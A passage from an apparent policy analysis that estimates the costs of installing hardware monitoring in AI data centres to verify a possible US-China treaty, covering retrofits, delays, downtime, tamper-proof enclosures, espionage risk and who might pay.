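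If a treaty takes effect after those 14 months and nobody has prepared, replacing transceivers throughout the 78 gigawatts will cost about $30 billion. If owners start ordering suitable transceivers now, they will pay about $1.7 billion extra for the new sites and $13 billion to retrofit the old ones, which is about half as much in total. They would be buying parts for a treaty that may never exist, but there is a good case for doing so because the parts are useful anyway. Cankaya reports that the industry is already moving towards the kind of fibre that taps need.

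Growth also makes it harder to keep the cost within Kokotajlo's estimate of single-digit billions of dollars. He and his interviewer discuss a deal that a president might pursue in 2028 or 2029. If power use doubles each year, AI chips will need about 136 gigawatts at the end of 2028, and retrofitting them at $500 per chip would cost $33 billion. To stay within the estimate, the equipment would have to cost less than about $150 per chip, or owners would need to have already built much of it in.

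A treaty that halts construction removes the advantage of building monitoring equipment into new data centres, because there would be none. MIRI's draft treaty would come close to halting construction of sites meant to train large models. Inspectors would then have to retrofit nearly every chip that was to keep running, and replacement chips would help only slowly. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year and their replacements come with monitoring equipment, half the stock will still lack it after 13 years. But a halt would also stop the retrofit bill from growing while manufacturers catch up.

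Some monitoring designs also can't be retrofitted. Baker and colleagues warn that a system that relies on security features inside chips might require states to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Computing equipment costs $26 billion per gigawatt, so replacing it would cost about two thirds as much as a new data centre. This is a strong reason to prefer external devices for existing sites, even if better chips eventually make monitoring cheaper.

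### Delay, downtime and slower computing

Delays in opening a data centre could cost its owner much more than monitoring equipment would. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre over a 12-year life. Opening a year late costs the owner $543 million, about 5.5 per cent of the data centre's life-cycle value, because revenue arrives later and some capital sits idle. A six-month delay costs $353 million and a three-month delay $178 million.

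At $500 per chip, monitoring equipment for 100 megawatts of IT power costs $24 million. A 12-day delay would cost about as much, a three-month delay more than seven times as much, and a one-year delay almost 23 times as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that the trends in their model are more reliable than any single figure, but the two longer delays would still cost more than the equipment even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

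The estimate applies to one data centre that opens late while the rest of the market is unaffected. If a treaty delayed every new site, AI chips would be scarcer and owners of running sites could charge more. Some of the cost would shift from the owners of late sites to their customers. If the delay were the same for everyone, no company would fall behind its competitors because of it.

Good planning could avoid most of the delay. The Carnegie model assumes that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and owners could order and install monitoring equipment during that time, but only if the equipment exists. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than two years engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor that attaches to existing chips, but that most verification methods need years of research. Cankaya expects taps for copper links to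 take at least a year before manufacturing can begin, and the taps would need cooperation from companies such as Nvidia.

Developers have only recently begun testing complete systems. The engineering firm Amodo describes two projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded "red team" of experts then tries to defeat the devices. The red team has technical control over the tests and publishes the results, including failures. Neither project has published prices. Extending these systems to all the world's running AI chips would mean equipping the equivalent of more than 200,000 racks of 72 chips each.

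Manufacturers might struggle to supply enough monitoring devices. In Cankaya's design, each group of 256 chips needs one optical switch and between four and seven FPGAs. Thirty-four gigawatts could power 16 million chips, which at that ratio would need about 64,000 switches and 250,000 to 450,000 FPGAs. Cankaya considers the switches a possible bottleneck, though recent market forecasts suggest that production may grow with demand. Development costs matter less at this scale, because even a billion-dollar research programme spread over 16 million chips would add only about $60 per chip.

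Installing equipment at a running site may also mean switching chips off. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million in revenue a month, or more than $6 million a day. The revenue lost in four days without any computing would slightly exceed the $24 million equipment cost. Installers could work on one group of chips at a time and use planned maintenance periods, but the total loss would still depend on how many hours each chip is off.

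If monitoring slowed the whole site by 1 per cent, the loss would be about $24 million a year, as much as the one-time cost of the equipment. Splitters cause no delay, but they weaken the signal. Cankaya cites data from Meta showing that some optical links in its data centres already receive much less light than most. A further loss of around 11 per cent would measurably increase failures, and even a brief fault on one link can interrupt a large training run. Devices that read copper links would add tens of nanoseconds at each step. Engineers will have to measure these effects on working clusters to find out whether the total slowdown is nearer to 0.1 or 5 per cent.

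A cheap device can also impose a restriction that costs chip owners money. Bandwidth limits that hinder training would need only minor changes to existing technology, according to Scher and Thiergart, but chips bought for training would lose part of their value. That loss should be counted as a cost of the treaty's rules rather than of monitoring, although owners may not distinguish between the two.

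Some tamper-proof enclosures would destroy the chip when they detect an attempt to open them, so false alarms could be expensive. If they destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a one-gigawatt site would lose 480 chips a year, worth about $18 million at recent Blackwell prices. Over five years, that would add about $90 million to a $240 million equipment bill. Designers could have the enclosure erase a secret key instead, which would save the chip but require another inspection before it could run again.

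Monitoring devices could help a foreign intelligence service steal a model, and the cost of this risk is the hardest to estimate. If the devices raised the chance of losing a $5 billion model by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $50 million, twice the cost of the equipment at a 100-megawatt site. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes reducing this risk by giving inspectors only signed hashes while the operator keeps the original records. The operator has to pay to store those records, and both sides have to check each other's devices. The extra checking makes the system more expensive, but it is probably worth the money if it persuades a military or a leading AI company to accept the equipment.

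### Who might pay

The owners of new data centres could afford the equipment. It would cost $24 million for a 100-megawatt site, less than the $43 million that "modest" tariffs on servers take off the site's value in the Carnegie model. Typical American state tax incentives are worth $338 million in the same model, so a government could compensate owners in full with a tax break about 7 per cent as large.

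Research is harder to fund this way, because there is no treaty yet and so no customer for the finished devices. IFP recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes and test sites, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation fund verification research. Baker and colleagues suggest DARPA, philanthropists and government AI safety institutes as funders.

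Some of the technology may find commercial buyers first. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* suggests that AI companies could use it to prove to customers that they are running the model they advertise. These sales would help pay for development, but a device good enough for a business contract might not withstand attacks by an intelligence agency. The workshop's participants found almost no community in China working on verification for AI treaties. If American agencies paid for all the research, Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust the result, so it would be worth publishing the designs and inviting Chinese engineers to test them early.

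Equipment with the same price per chip would cost more per unit of computing power at sites with weaker chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger has about 113,000 chips with the combined capacity of 81,000 H100s, while one Blackwell chip provides about 2.5 H100e. Equipment at $500 per chip therefore costs about $700 per H100e at Horinger and $200 at an American site that uses only Blackwells. China might reasonably ask for costs to be shared according to computing power, or for each government to pay for the equipment it wants to install in the other's data centres.

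### Whether low cost makes agreement likelier

Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy work done now can improve the prospects for an agreement by reducing its costs and security concerns. The argument is stronger for security than for equipment prices. A treaty's limits would cost far more than the devices that monitor them, so a government willing to accept the limits is unlikely to reject them over the price of the devices. If a treaty required owners to switch off a tenth of the world's running AI chips, they would lose nearly $7 billion a month at the revenue in the Carnegie model. In less than six weeks, their losses would exceed the $8 billion needed to equip all 34 gigawatts at $500 per chip.

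Friedman sees a larger obstacle in the disagreement between the United States and China over who should be ahead. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which could make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Cheaper sensors would not settle that dispute. Participants in the verification workshop also disagreed about how far working equipment would change leaders' decisions, and some expected governments to keep favouring faster AI development even if they could verify a slowdown.

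Kokotajlo's group is optimistic about the cost of the hardware but gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Ready-made equipment would matter most if a crisis changed the governments' minds. They could then start installing devices within months, whereas without earlier research they might have to wait years for them or switch data centres off.
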